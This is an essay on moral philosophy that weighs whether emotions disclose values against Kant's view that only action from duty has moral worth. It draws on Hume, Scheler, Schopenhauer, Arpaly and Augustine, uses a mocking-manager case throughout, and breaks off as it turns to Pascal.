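# Feeling and reason in moral evaluation: whether emotions disclose values, and the case against Kant's rationalism

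## What the dispute is about

Moral evaluation means finding actions, people and institutions good or bad, as when we call a remark cruel, a sacrifice noble or a verdict unfair. Most of it involves feeling, and philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what the feeling contributes. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that reason alone grounds morality, and that an action has moral worth only when the person does it because it is her duty. David Hume (1711–1776) held that moral distinctions come from human sentiment.

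Max Scheler (1874–1928) was a German philosopher and a pioneer of phenomenology, a movement that aimed to describe experience as people live through it. In his main work on ethics, *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (1913–1916), he argued against Kant that people discover through feeling what is valuable, and that feeling has its own order, which reasoning neither supplies nor replaces.

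### One case, three descriptions

Suppose a manager opens a team meeting by reading a junior colleague's report aloud in a mocking voice. The colleague goes red. Two people laugh, and others look down at the table. Ruth, who has no stake in the report, feels indignant before she has put any thought into words.

On one description, Ruth became aware of the reading's cruelty by feeling indignant. Someone beside her who felt nothing could have taken accurate minutes and still missed the cruelty, much as a colour-blind driver can report which traffic light is on without seeing the red. Ruth could still be mistaken. If the colleague had asked for the performance as a joke at his own expense, it was not cruel. Velázquez (2022), in *Feeling in Values*, traces a view of this kind from Scheler to recent philosophers who compare emotions with sense perception. On their account, fear is appropriate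 when its object is dangerous, whether or not the frightened person has first classified it as dangerous.

A follower of Kant would say instead that Ruth must use reason to judge whether the manager acted wrongly. She has to ask what principle he was acting on, whether everyone could act on it, and whether he was using the colleague merely as a means. Her indignation may match the answer, but it may also mislead her, since it might be stronger because she dislikes the manager, or absent if she found the colleague tiresome. Kant thought people need feeling to apply moral principles well, but he denied it any authority over those principles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* makes clear, he thought it took some attunement to other people's feelings, and some grasp of social convention, to keep friendly banter from becoming disrespectful mockery.

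The description that comes from Hume starts with the facts Ruth knows: what the manager read out, who laughed and how the colleague looked. However long she goes over these facts, she will not find wrongness among them. She will find her own disapproval, and people call such conduct vicious because they feel disapproval like hers. Sentiment works by gilding and staining "all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment", as Hume put it. Not every hostile feeling is a moral response, and mere pleasure at having a new reason to dislike the manager would not be one. Ruth has to consider his conduct from what Hume called a general point of view, setting aside her own interest while still responding to the people involved.

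The three descriptions differ more clearly if we suppose that everyone in the room, Ruth included, was only amused. If feeling discloses values, they all missed a cruelty that was there. For Kant, the mockery would be wrong in the same way as before, and any of them could still work that out. For Hume, their amusement doesn't determine whether the mockery was a vice, because they may not be looking from the general point of view. But if no one who did look from that point of view would disapprove of mockery like this, it would not be a vice.

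Velázquez observes that rationalists and emotivists (who take moral judgments to express feelings), though usually seen as opponents, agree that emotions have no rationality of their own, so any standard for them has to come from outside, from a formal law or from usefulness. Scheler rejected that assumption. Velázquez's observation fits Hume only loosely, since Hume's general point of view corrects feelings partly through another feeling, sympathy, which widens the range of people whose misery or happiness a spectator responds to.

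### Knowing, being moved, deserving credit

Someone who asks whether morality rests on feeling or on reason may be asking how people know what is good or bad, what moves them to act on it, or what gives an action moral worth. Moral worth is the credit an action earns from its motive, beyond being right. In the case of the meeting, we can ask separately how Ruth knows that the manager did wrong, what moves her to say so, and why she would deserve credit for speaking up.

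The question of knowledge requires a distinction between how people arrive at their moral verdicts and what justifies those verdicts. In his private notes, Kant allowed that theories of a "moral sense", which trace moral judgment to a special feeling, explain rather well how people judge, but he denied that they could justify a single judgment. So a person can accept that Ruth's indignation caused her verdict and still insist that only reasoning could show the verdict to be right.

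Hume thought that reason alone cannot move people to act. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Ruth can work out by reasoning that a word from her would stop the performance, but Hume argued that this knowledge won't move her to speak if she is indifferent to whether it stops. Kant thought that reason could move a person by itself. He added that in human beings this also involves a feeling he called respect, which reason itself produces through awareness of the moral law.

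They disagree more sharply about moral worth. If Ruth feels nothing for the colleague and speaks up only because it is right, Kant thinks her action has moral worth. For Hume, it suggests a gap in her character, and she might well reproach herself for lacking the sympathy that would have moved most people. They are closer on whether anyone actually acts from duty alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume seems to have accepted that this happens, while Kant doubted that it ever had.

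One can side with reason on one of these questions and with feeling on another, as Kant may have done, at least early on. *Kant's Principia Diiudicationis and Executionis* (Walsh 2024) examines the lectures on ethics that Kant gave in the 1770s, before his major works on morality appeared. In them, he told his students to distinguish the guideline from the incentive. The guideline determines what is morally good, and the understanding can grasp it without help from feeling. The incentive is moral feeling, which "lies in the heart" and moves a person to follow the guideline. Kant thought that earlier moralists had confused the two, and that as long as they did so "everything in morality has been erroneous".

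Scholars disagree about how closely Kant connects moral judgment and motivation in these lectures. On the usual reading, he did not yet think that moral judgment produces the motive to act on it. Education and habit had to bring a person's natural feelings into line with what the understanding approved. That would make the Kant of the 1770s a rationalist about moral knowledge who relied on feeling for motivation. Walsh argues that Kant already thought the judgment itself produces the motivating feeling, provided the person has cultivated the capacity for it. Even if Walsh is right, Kant's own distinction between guideline and incentive stands.

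A person might also hold the opposite combination of views, that Ruth discovered the cruelty by feeling it, but deserves credit only if she speaks up because the act was cruel and not just to vent her anger. These two claims are consistent, so an argument about one question may have no bearing on the others. For example, sympathy could be too fickle to rely on as a motive and still be a good source of information about what other people are going through.

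### The vocabulary

Scheler used "value" to mean a quality, such as noble, cruel, beautiful or holy, that makes something good or bad, whereas in ordinary speech a person's values are the things she cares about. A good is a thing that bears such a quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011) gives the example of an oak tree, which is green and large but also beautiful and magnificent. The tree is a good and its beauty is a value. If someone fells the tree, the world has one good fewer, but beauty itself is unchanged. Cruelty is also a value, though a negative one, and the manager's performance bears it. The distinction between values and goods leaves room for the position that morality depends on values but not on which goods happen to exist or who wants them.

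Philosophers call a mental state *intentional* when it is about something or directed at something. This sense of the word has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. A person sees a boat or fears a bear, but an ache in the lower back, on the usual view, isn't about anything. In practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) brings out, this means that an angry person can defend her anger by pointing to someone's insulting tone, whereas she can only explain a backache.

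Philosophers explain this by distinguishing two objects of an emotion. Its *particular object* is what the emotion is about, here the manager's mockery. Its *formal object* is the property that a person implicitly ascribes to that thing by having the emotion, such as danger for fear, or a slight or an offence for anger. An emotion fits when its particular object has that property. Ruth's indignation can therefore be right or wrong about the mockery, at least if emotions do ascribe properties to things, which is one of the points in dispute.

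"Feeling" is used loosely in this discussion. It covers *feeling-states*, such as aches and tingles, which are conditions a person is in and are not by themselves about anything. It also covers what Scheler called intentional feeling, in which, he claimed, a person becomes aware of a value. An *emotion*, such as fear or indignation, usually has several parts. Someone who meets a grizzly on a path takes the animal to be dangerous, her heart races, she has an unpleasant sensation, her jaw drops, she is inclined to run, and she can attend to nothing else. Theorists disagree about which of these parts makes the episode fear. The psychologist William James thought it was the feeling of the bodily changes. The standard objection, which the entry on emotion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out, is that this theory does not account for what fear is about, since a frightened hiker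 is afraid of the bear and not of her own pulse.

*Moods* are states like being low or elated, with no evident object. *Emotions, moods, and intentionality* distinguishes them from emotions by asking what the state is of or about. If there is an answer, such as "the tiger", the state is an emotion. If there is none, it is probably a mood, though some philosophers maintain that moods have the world as a whole as their object. Ruth may have an emotion, a bodily feeling and a mood at once. She is indignant about the mockery, her stomach is tight, and she has been irritable since breakfast. It can be hard for her to tell how much each contributes to what she feels, and anyone who wants to treat indignation as a source of knowledge has to account for that difficulty.

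Knowledge is *a priori* when it does not rest on generalising from observed cases. For example, nobody establishes that seven and five make twelve by counting many piles of stones. Kant insisted that the supreme principle of morality must be a priori, arguing that observing how people act cannot show how they ought to act. A priori knowledge need not be inborn or precede all experience. Scheler could therefore agree with Kant that ethics has an a priori basis while holding that people find it within their experience of values.

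The two men disagreed about what such a basis could look like. A *formal* ethics rests on the form of a principle alone. Kant's best-known test asks whether a person could will that everyone act on her maxim, the principle behind her action, and the test contains no list of good and bad things. A *non-formal* ethics rests on the content of values, for example that cruelty is bad or that some values rank above others. "Non-formal" translates Scheler's German word *material*, which here means "having content." Kant thought that only a formal principle could bind everyone unconditionally. Scheler thought that content could be a priori too, and much of his quarrel with Kant is about this claim.

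*Phenomenology*, finally, is the careful description of how things present themselves to the person experiencing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenology* traces the approach to Franz Brentano (1838–1917), who separated describing and classifying mental acts from finding their causes, and to Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), who launched the movement with his *Logical Investigations* of 1900–01. A psychologist looking for the causes of Ruth's indignation might learn that she was bullied at school, whereas a phenomenologist asks what indignation is like as a type of experience. It is directed outward, in this case at the mockery, and presents the mockery as something that ought not to be happening. People can rarely describe a strong emotion while feeling it, so phenomenologists mostly rely on their familiarity with that type of emotion.

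Descriptions like this are evidence about how things appear to people, and readers can check them against their own experience, but they do not establish whether things are as they appear. Hume could accept this description of Ruth's indignation and reply that the mockery looks that way to her because her disapproval has coloured it.

### Who holds what

In his mature work, Kant held that reason has the highest authority over what is right, that it can move the will, and that only action from duty has moral worth. He had not always thought so. In the 1760s he wrote that the British moralists Hume, Shaftesbury and Francis Hutcheson had come farthest in finding the first principles of morality. A different tradition, which begins with Augustine (354–430) and Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), holds that love has a right order and that the heart has its own reasons. Brentano developed this idea into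 a philosophical psychology in which loving and hating can be correct or incorrect. Scheler then used Husserl's phenomenology to argue that feeling makes people aware of values and their ranking. Hume belongs with the sentimentalists, who hold that moral values or moral judgments depend on human sentiments, though later sentimentalists disagree about how they depend on them.

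## Kant: why only acting from duty has moral worth

Kant begins *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation, which he expects any reader to grant. Intelligence, courage and self-control are good in most people, but they make a villain more dangerous. A good will keeps its worth even when it achieves nothing. To find out what makes a will good, Kant examines why people do the right thing.

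### The shopkeeper and the philanthropists

In Kant's example, a shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child. Duty requires this, but fixed prices are also good for business, and Kant sees no reason to think the man acts from honesty or fondness for his customers. Kant therefore gives him no moral credit, and few readers have disagreed.

Debate over the last two centuries has focused on Kant's example of the philanthropist. Kant writes that some people are so sympathetic by nature that they enjoy spreading happiness, with no thought of vanity or gain. When such a person helps someone in distress, his action is right and even "amiable", but it has no true moral worth. Kant ranks it with actions done from love of honour. That motive often happens to serve the common good, and when it does, it deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem".

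Kant then supposes that grief has left the man unmoved by other people's troubles. He still has the means to help, and he overcomes his numbness and does so only because it is his duty. Kant says his action now has moral worth for the first time. Kant also describes another man, honest but cold by temperament, who bears his own sufferings patiently and expects others to do the same. If this man helps from duty, Kant holds, his character has a higher worth than a good-natured temperament could give him.

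Kant reads the biblical command to love one's neighbour, and even one's enemy, as a command to do people good from duty, even against a strong dislike of them. He reasons that nobody can feel affection on command. He calls this doing good from duty "practical" love and contrasts it with "pathological" love, which is affection that comes over someone independently of her principles. "Pathological" here comes from the Greek for what a person undergoes and does not imply illness.

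Kant uses unsympathetic helpers as examples partly because it is hard to tell whether someone acts from duty when he also wants to do the thing anyway, a point Kant makes before giving the examples. Removing the desire to help makes the motive of duty easier to see. Kant does not say that the sympathetic man acts wrongly, or that he would be a better man without his sympathy.

### Why inclination is not enough

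The cases appeal to the reader's judgment. For the argument behind them, we also need Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), which scholars call the second *Critique*. Together, the two books argue roughly as follows.

1. An action has moral worth only if the person's motive makes it no accident that she acted rightly.
2. Inclination moves a person towards what she happens to want, and this coincides with what is right only in some circumstances.
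3. So a person who does the right thing from inclination alone does it by luck.
4. A moral law binds every rational being, whatever that being happens to feel.
5. A principle that moves people only through the pleasure they expect depends on what each of them enjoys, so it cannot be a moral law.
6. If no object of desire may settle what to do, only the form of a law remains, which is the requirement to act on principles that could hold for everyone.
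7. Someone who acts on that requirement governs herself by her own reason, while someone who acts only as her feelings prompt her does not.
8. So an action has moral worth only if the person does it because the law requires it, that is, from duty.

The claim about luck is the most persuasive part of Kant's argument. He calls a merely outward agreement with the moral law "contingent and precarious", because a motive that isn't moral will now and then produce right actions but more often wrong ones. Herman (1981), in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty*, gives an example that philosophers still use. Late at night, someone sees a person struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy prompts her to help, but it would prompt her just as strongly if the person were a thief, and nothing in the feeling itself leads her to check.

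Kant bases the claim that a moral law binds every rational being on what he takes people to mean by duty. On his reading, "You ought not to lie" applies to all rational beings, not only to human beings or to people of a certain temperament. He develops this into Theorem I of the second *Critique*. Suppose a principle guides someone only because she wants some object, such as wealth or a friend's happiness. According to Kant, the pleasure she expects from the object connects it to her will. But she can learn what will please her only from experience, not a priori, and the answer differs from one being to another. Such a principle may serve as her own maxim, but it lacks the necessity of a law. Kant adds that even if all human beings took pleasure in exactly the same things, their agreement would be contingent, so it could not supply that necessity.

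In Theorem II, Kant goes further and claims that all such principles are of one kind and come under self-love, or the desire for one's own happiness. He thinks it makes no difference whether the pleasure comes from the senses or the intellect. The same man, he observes, may return an instructive book unread so as not to miss a hunt, leave in the middle of a fine speech so as not to be late for dinner, or turn away a poor man he would normally enjoy helping because he has only enough money for the theatre. Kant reasons that if the man can weigh such different things against each other, he must be comparing how agreeable he expects each to be. Kant likens him to someone who wants gold to spend and doesn't care whether it came from a mountain or from river sand.

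Theorem II is the weakest part of the argument. A man who gives a beggar a coin may be thinking about the beggar's hunger the whole time, and if he feels pleased afterwards, it doesn't follow that he did it for the pleasure. The English bishop Joseph Butler made this point in 1726, noting that people could hardly enjoy helping others unless they already cared about something besides their own enjoyment. But Kant can give up the theorem and keep much of the rest. Even if some people care about others without seeking their own pleasure, it is a contingent fact that they do, and a moral law has to bind those who don't.

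The claim about self-government depends on Kant's account of freedom. Kant imagines a man who says that his lust is irresistible. If the man knew he would be hanged as soon as he had satisfied it, he would find that he could resist. This case only sets one inclination against another. In a second case, the man's ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable man. He may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. Kant concludes that the man knows he can act against even his love of life, because he knows that he ought to. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), Kant says that impulses affect human choice but do not determine it, and that a choice impulses alone could determine would be that of a brute.

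Unlike an animal, the sympathetic philanthropist could have done otherwise, so he is still free. Kant objects that the philanthropist takes his principle from his temperament, which he did not choose, whereas the man who helps from duty takes it from his own reason.

### The false promise

The requirement to act on principles that could hold for everyone has content when applied, though it sounds empty in the abstract. In Kant's example, a man in difficulty considers making a promise he does not intend to keep. He could ask whether this would be prudent. It might not be, since he could lose more by losing people's trust than he gained by lying. But that is a calculation about consequences, and in another case it might favour lying.

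To learn whether a false promise would be right, a person in difficulty has to state his maxim, which is roughly to get out of difficulties by making false promises. He then asks whether he could will that everyone act on it as a law. He could not, because if everyone in difficulty made false promises, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get out of trouble by making one. He would have to will both a world in which people believe his promise and a law that destroys their reason to believe it.

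Kant objects that the liar wants everyone to follow a rule but makes an exception for himself. He isn't predicting that one lie will destroy the practice of promising. The test has two well-known problems. Its result depends on how the maxim is worded, and a narrow enough wording will let almost anything pass. It also seems to condemn innocent plans, such as shopping early to avoid the crowds, which would fail if everyone tried them. Kantians have worked a great deal on both problems. The test bears on the question of moral worth because applying it requires no feeling. A man with no sympathy at all for the person he meant to deceive could still apply it.

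### What Kant leaves to feeling

Kant uses "feeling" to mean the capacity for pleasure and displeasure, which he holds express nothing in the object. Someone's sensation of red helps her know a rose, but her pleasure in the red concerns only how the rose affects her. An inclination is a habitual desire, which Kant ties to pleasure. On this theory, sympathy can only make someone want to relieve another person's suffering; it cannot reveal that the suffering is bad. Ruth's indignation at the mocking manager would likewise be a fact only about Ruth. Kant offers little argument for this view of feeling, which Scheler later made one of his main targets.

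Kant does give the feeling of respect a part in moral motivation, and in the second *Critique* he explains how it arises. People want to be happy, and they tend to think well of themselves before they have earned it. When someone recognises that the moral law binds her, she has to limit her pursuit of happiness to what the law allows, and her unearned self-esteem collapses. Kant calls this painful effect humiliation. But the law that humbles her comes from her own reason, so she also feels elevated by it, and as her self-conceit weakens, the law has more influence on her. Kant claims to know a priori that this must happen in any rational being with inclinations, because such a being will feel any check on its inclinations. God has no inclinations, so he would not feel respect.

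To illustrate respect, Kant quotes the French writer Fontenelle, who said that he bowed before a great man but that his mind did not. Kant replies that his own mind bows before a humble, plain man more upright than himself, whether he likes it or not, and however high he holds his head to remind the man of his own higher rank. Strictly speaking, his respect is for the moral law, since the man's conduct proves that people can obey it.

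In a note in the *Groundwork*, Kant anticipates the complaint that, by appealing to respect, he is taking refuge in "an obscure feeling". He answers that respect is an effect of the moral law on a person, not its cause. On his view, people also don't use respect to judge which actions are right. Its role in action is less clear. Kant calls respect the only moral motive, but he also says that the law determines the will directly, with no feeling in between. He admits that human reason cannot explain how a law could do that. This is a serious gap, because his theory has to show, against Hume, that reason can move people by itself.

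Kant also gives sympathy a role. In a later part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that people have a duty to take an active part in the fate of others, and so an indirect duty to cultivate the compassionate feelings that nature gave them. They should seek out the places where the poor live, and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. He says nature planted these feelings in people to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. But if a friend is suffering and no one can help him, Kant sees no duty to suffer along with him, since that would only add to the ills in the world.

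Scholars disagree about sympathy's role here. It might be a reserve motive for people whose sense of duty is weak. It might also help people notice who needs what, which they could hardly learn if they stayed away from sickrooms. In that case feeling does more than Kant's theory seems to allow, unless it only directs a person's attention and she then uses imagination and understanding to work out what others need. Several recent interpreters hold that, for Kant, people cannot fulfil their duties to others without sympathetic feeling. Hildebrand (2023), in *Feeling, cognition, and the eighteenth-century context of Kantian sympathy*, argues that these interpreters misunderstand both Kant and the period in which he wrote.

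### Does duty spoil kindness?

Around 1796 the poet Friedrich Schiller published a pair of couplets about a man who likes helping his friends and worries that he is therefore not virtuous. He is advised to try to despise them, and then to do with disgust what duty commands.

This caricatures Kant. He never advises anyone to get rid of a friendly inclination, and a year later he was telling people to cultivate such inclinations. He had already answered a more serious version of the complaint. In a 1793 essay, Schiller objected that Kant presented duty so harshly that it frightened the graces away. Kant replied that doing one's duty with a cheerful heart is a sign of genuine virtue, and that a person who obeys in a slavish mood secretly hates the law.

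The joke does raise a real difficulty, because most people who help a friend both want to help and think that they should. Kant writes in the second *Critique* that it is "even dangerous" to let other motives co-operate with the moral law, which raises the question of whether these people get any credit. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Henson suggested that Kant might have had two notions of moral worth. The first is like a medal for bravery, which a soldier can win only against the odds. A person earns this kind of worth only when no inclination helps her. Kant need not think it better, all things considered, to lack the inclination, just as people who award medals need not wish for more battles. The second notion is like a satisfactory report on someone's fitness. Her sense of duty has to be strong enough to have produced the action by itself, but it does not matter if she also wanted to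 do it.

Herman took Henson's proposals seriously but accepted neither. A shopkeeper's sense of duty may be strong enough to keep him honest while honesty is also profitable, but fail when honesty loses him money. If so, his honesty today still depends partly on luck. On Herman's reading, an action has moral worth when the person acts from duty, whatever else she feels. In *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Ferguson discusses Noa Latham's objection that it makes no sense to have several motives for an action yet act on only one. Latham concludes that we should take Kant at his word and accept that duty must be the sole motive. The warning about co-operating motives supports Latham. But a person can surely be fond of a friend and still keep a promise to him only because she made it, so Herman's distinction does not seem senseless.

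Arthur Schopenhauer raised a deeper objection in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840). He held that only compassion gives an action moral worth, and he found Kant's example of a man who helps others from duty, without sympathy, repellent. He describes two young men, Caius and Titus, who each plan to murder a rival in love and then give up the plan. Schopenhauer lets the reader choose Caius's reason from several moral theories. In the Kantian version, Caius reflected that his maxim could not be a universal law and that he would have been treating his rival merely as a means. Titus says that while preparing the murder he saw clearly for the first time what would happen to his rival, and felt sorry for him. Schopenhauer asks which of them is the better man.

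This objection applies to Kant himself. Schopenhauer agrees with him that self-interest destroys moral worth, but denies that compassion is self-interested, and the example of Titus supports Schopenhauer. Titus was thinking about another man's death, not about any agreeable feeling of his own, so Theorem II misdescribes him. Kant chose a more convenient example, a philanthropist who takes "inner gratification" in other people's joy. Kant can still reply that Titus's compassion depended on luck. If Titus had been less imaginative, or his rival less pitiable, he might have committed the murder, whereas Caius's reason would have protected any victim. Yet Caius might also have reasoned badly, or reasoned well and not cared about the result, so duty does not remove luck altogether.

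Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argues that modern ethical theories separate what is valuable from what motivates people. Friendship is valuable, but people cannot have it if they are moved only by the considerations that these theories put forward. He imagines a patient who is bored after a long illness when Smith comes to visit again. The patient thanks him so warmly that Smith protests that he is only doing what he thinks is his duty. This sounds like modesty at first, but as they talk, it becomes clear that Smith means it literally and did not come because of the patient at all. Stocker aims this criticism at utilitarians as much as at Kantians.

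In an essay from the same year, Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might justify his saving her by saying that it is permissible, in situations like this, to save one's wife. Williams thought this justification gave the husband "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he saved her simply because she was his wife.

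Herman answers that duty can act as a limiting condition. Smith can go to the hospital because he likes the patient, provided that he would stay away if going were wrong, for instance because he had promised to look after someone's children that afternoon. Marcia Baron defends Kant along similar lines in *Kantian Ethics Almost without Apology* (1995). She argues that acting from duty is mainly a matter of governing one's conduct over time by a commitment to doing what is right, rather than a feature of isolated actions. Someone with that commitment can visit a friend or rescue her husband without thinking about duty, though she will stop if she sees that something is morally wrong.

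Stocker and Williams therefore misread Kant if they mean that he forbids people to act from love. But when Smith visits out of affection, with duty only as a backup motive, he does not act from duty, so by Kant's rule his visit still has no moral worth. Herman later granted that permission to act from affection does not fully meet the objection, and Isserow's *Doubts About Duty as a Secondary Motive* challenges this Kantian defence more directly. A Kantian could reply that moral worth isn't the only thing to admire in a person, and that a friend who wanted moral credit for visiting would be an odd friend. That reply is reasonable for friends, but less convincing for a stranger who stops to help at a road accident because she can't bear to see someone in pain.

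### Credit for responding to the right reasons

In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly agrees with Kant that the shopkeeper deserves no credit because he does the right thing by accident. But she denies that this depends on how often the profit motive leads people astray. Even if an invisible hand ensured that greed always produced fair prices, the greedy shopkeeper would deserve no credit, because his reason for charging them has nothing to do with what makes them fair. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* out of a love of scandal and so happens to read a superior book. Arpaly rejects Kant's conclusion that only acting from duty has moral worth. In her view, a person deserves moral praise for doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right, even without recognising them as moral reasons or thinking about duty.

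On this account, acting from duty isn't enough for moral worth. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He very much wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He acts from a sense of duty, yet it still seems to be luck that Tamara is safe. A Kantian can object that Ron is following a gross mistake about the moral law rather than the law itself. That objection is fair, and Arpaly allows that a sense of duty might be sufficient in someone who also has moral knowledge. But then conscientiousness has value only if the person is right about morality.

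A sense of duty is not necessary for moral worth either. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps a man escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Her later paper *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* gives a more ordinary example. Ted drinks and gambles, and doubts that he is a moral person, but he cares that people not be miserable. When his friend Clarissa has a crisis, he correctly judges that a drink would help her relax and talk, and he buys her one, although he believes that drinking is immoral. If buying the drink was right because it served her welfare, he acted for the right reason and against his idea of duty.

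Arpaly also offers another explanation of why Kant's grieving philanthropist is impressive. He may care about other people so much that even grief doesn't stop him from helping, so he need not have exchanged a worthless motive for a worthy one. Someone who helps only when her own life is going well may have the same reason for helping but care less, just as two people may both go to the gym for their health although only one is devoted to it. If Kant's cold man has to drag himself to help even at the best of times, he may not care very much. Arpaly grants that Kant says too little about him to settle this, since many things can make a person seem cold. Still, her account explains why readers tend to admire the grieving man more readily than the cold one, while Kant's does not, because both men act from duty.

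How much of this counts against Kant depends on what makes an action right. If a stranger's need is part of what makes it right to help her, then a sympathetic man who responds to that need has the right reason. If helping is right only because no one could will indifference as a universal law, he has missed the reason, and Kant's verdict stands. *Moral Worth and Normative Ethics* instead starts from judgments about which actions have moral worth and uses them to argue for a view of what makes actions right. It disagrees with Kant about actions done from altruism, and concludes that wellbeing is one of at least two important moral factors. A committed Kantian will reject the judgment about altruism and so won't be persuaded, but the argument should carry weight with anyone who is more confident that the sympathetic man deserves credit than they are in any theory of rightness.

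Some philosophers, including Isserow, have defended the view that both motives can earn moral worth. Arpaly's later paper argues against it. She imagines Diana, who wants to do whatever is right, and Deirdre, who cares about the things that actually make actions right, such as people's welfare and autonomy. As long as their moral beliefs are true, they behave alike. Then a teacher convinces them both that morality requires something that is actually wrong. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre refuses, even though she now believes that refusing is immoral.

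The argument begins with Kant's thought that a good will keeps its worth even when it fails. If Diana's motive gives right actions moral worth, she is not to blame when the same motive leads her to do wrong through an honest mistake. So honest moral mistakes must excuse people from blame. Arpaly then compares them with mistakes of fact. A woman who gives a man poison, honestly believing it is vitamins, is not to blame. If she gives him vitamins believing they are poison, she deserves no credit. If moral mistakes work the same way, anyone who does right while believing it wrong, including Ted, deserves no credit. But if Deirdre's motive gives actions moral worth, Ted does deserve credit. So Diana's and Deirdre's motives cannot both give actions moral worth.

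Someone who wants to keep both can deny that a mistake about morality is like a mistake about vitamins, since that comparison is the part of the argument most open to challenge. If the comparison holds, each side has to accept something awkward. Defenders of duty have to excuse the sincere fanatic, provided that he came by his beliefs honestly, and defenders of right reasons have to praise some people for acting against their consciences.

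Cunningham, in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, argues that neither the account based on right-making reasons nor the one based on rightness itself ensures that people who deserve credit do right non-accidentally. He thinks the first credits people who make serious moral mistakes and the second is too restrictive. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, thinks the right-reasons view is promising but cannot capture how much moral worth an action has, although Arpaly had introduced depth of concern to account for differences of degree.

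In *Duty and Deontology*, Herman changes the Kantian side of the debate by treating duty as a principle for deliberating about values rather than a verdict on which of two options a person must take. If duty already directs a person to consider what someone else needs, then acting from duty is not very different from acting for the right reasons, and Kant's grieving philanthropist may be doing both.

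Kant denied that the cheerful philanthropist's actions have any moral worth. Arpaly observes that people notice more about whatever they care about, as a bird-lover notices the bird on a roof. Someone with moral concern is more likely to see that a stranger is in distress, or that a joke could hurt. If the philanthropist's sympathy helps him notice the reasons he acts on in this way, Kant was wrong to class it with the love of honour.

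## The order of the heart in Augustine and Pascal

Kant judged a motive by whether it was duty or inclination. Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, asked instead what a person loves and whether she loves it as much as it deserves. He thought loves could be correct or incorrect, and that being good was largely a matter of getting them right.

### Virtue as the order of love

In *The City of God*, Augustine defines virtue as "the order of love". He gives this definition while discussing the Genesis story in which the "sons of God" marry the "daughters of men" for their beauty. Augustine takes the sons of God to be devout people who abandoned their holy way of life to win these women. In his view, beauty is a good gift of God, and the men went wrong by preferring this lower good to a higher one.

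Augustine gives the example of a miser who prefers gold to justice, and puts the fault in the man, not the gold. Elsewhere in the book, he treats other vices the same way. Praise and power are not wrong in themselves, but a boastful person loves applause so much that he makes light of his conscience, and a proud person loves his own power so much that he despises any higher authority. People can therefore do evil without wanting anything evil, because the evil lies in their will giving up something better for something less good.

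Suppose the miser hires a labourer, who finishes the job and asks for his wages. The miser knows he owes them. He cares a little about fairness, and would be fair if it cost him nothing. But he cares more about his coins, so he invents a fault in the work and refuses to pay. Coins and fairness are both good. If he cared twice as much about each, he would still cheat the labourer, because his mistake is ranking coins above fairness.

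Augustine, in *On Christian Doctrine*, observes that even a miser buys bread, parting with money he loves because he values his health more. The miser is right to rank health above gold, but he also ranks gold above justice. He doesn't need to learn to hate gold, since he can spend it on bread without hating it. If he came to love justice more than gold, he would pay a labourer what he owes him as readily as he pays for bread. Kant would give him credit for paying the labourer from duty even while he still loved gold more. On Augustine's definition of virtue, he would have done the right thing but would not yet be virtuous.

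Augustine describes the just person as someone who "forms an unprejudiced estimate of things" and keeps his affections under control. He loves everything he should and nothing he shouldn't, and he loves each thing as much as it deserves relative to other things. Augustine says people should love God more than themselves, and should love another person more than their own bodies, because another person can join them in enjoying God and a body cannot.

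Augustine's description of the just person mentions an estimate as well as affections. If the just person first judges what things are worth and then adjusts his love to match, Augustine has a standard for correct love, but he has not shown what Scheler needed, which is that people find out what things are worth by loving them.

### Using, enjoying and being carried

Augustine also distinguishes between enjoying a thing and using it. To enjoy something is to rest in it with satisfaction for its own sake, and to use it is to employ it in getting something else that one rightly desires. Augustine compares human beings to exiles who need transport to get home but find the countryside so beautiful and the motion so pleasant that they no longer want to arrive. The miser makes this mistake with money. Coins are for buying bread and paying wages, but he finds his satisfaction in having them.

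Augustine argues that only God is a proper object of enjoyment. He asks whether we should love a person for his own sake or for the sake of something else, and answers, a little tentatively, that we should love people for the sake of God. For Augustine, this includes wanting a friend to share in the greatest happiness there is, so it is warmer than using the friend as a means. But Stocker's hospital patient might be no happier with a visitor who came for the sake of God than with one who came from duty. And a reader who does not believe in God cannot accept the top of Augustine's ranking, or his reason for placing another person above one's own body.

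In *Confessions*, Augustine explains how love moves people by drawing on ancient physics, in which each body's weight carries it to its proper place. Weight in this sense can pull upwards as well as down. A stone falls, but fire rises, and oil poured under water comes up to the surface. Bodies are restless until they reach their places. "My weight is my love", Augustine writes, and it carries him wherever he goes. He agrees with Hume that people go where their affections take them but, unlike Hume, thinks that there is a place where they ought to end up.

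A stone cannot fall in the wrong direction, however, so the comparison does not explain how a love can be someone's fault. Augustine relies on the will to explain this. He insists that the will turns to lesser goods voluntarily, which is why God is just in punishing it. But he also says that people rise towards God through God's gift, the Holy Spirit, so the miser, who can put his loves out of order by himself, needs help to set them right.

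### What Pascal meant by the heart

Blaise Pascal was a mathematician and physicist who spent his last years on a defence of Christianity. He died before finishing it, and his notes for it make up most of the *Pensées*. Editors have arranged these notes in different orders; the numbers used here are Léon Brunschvicg's.

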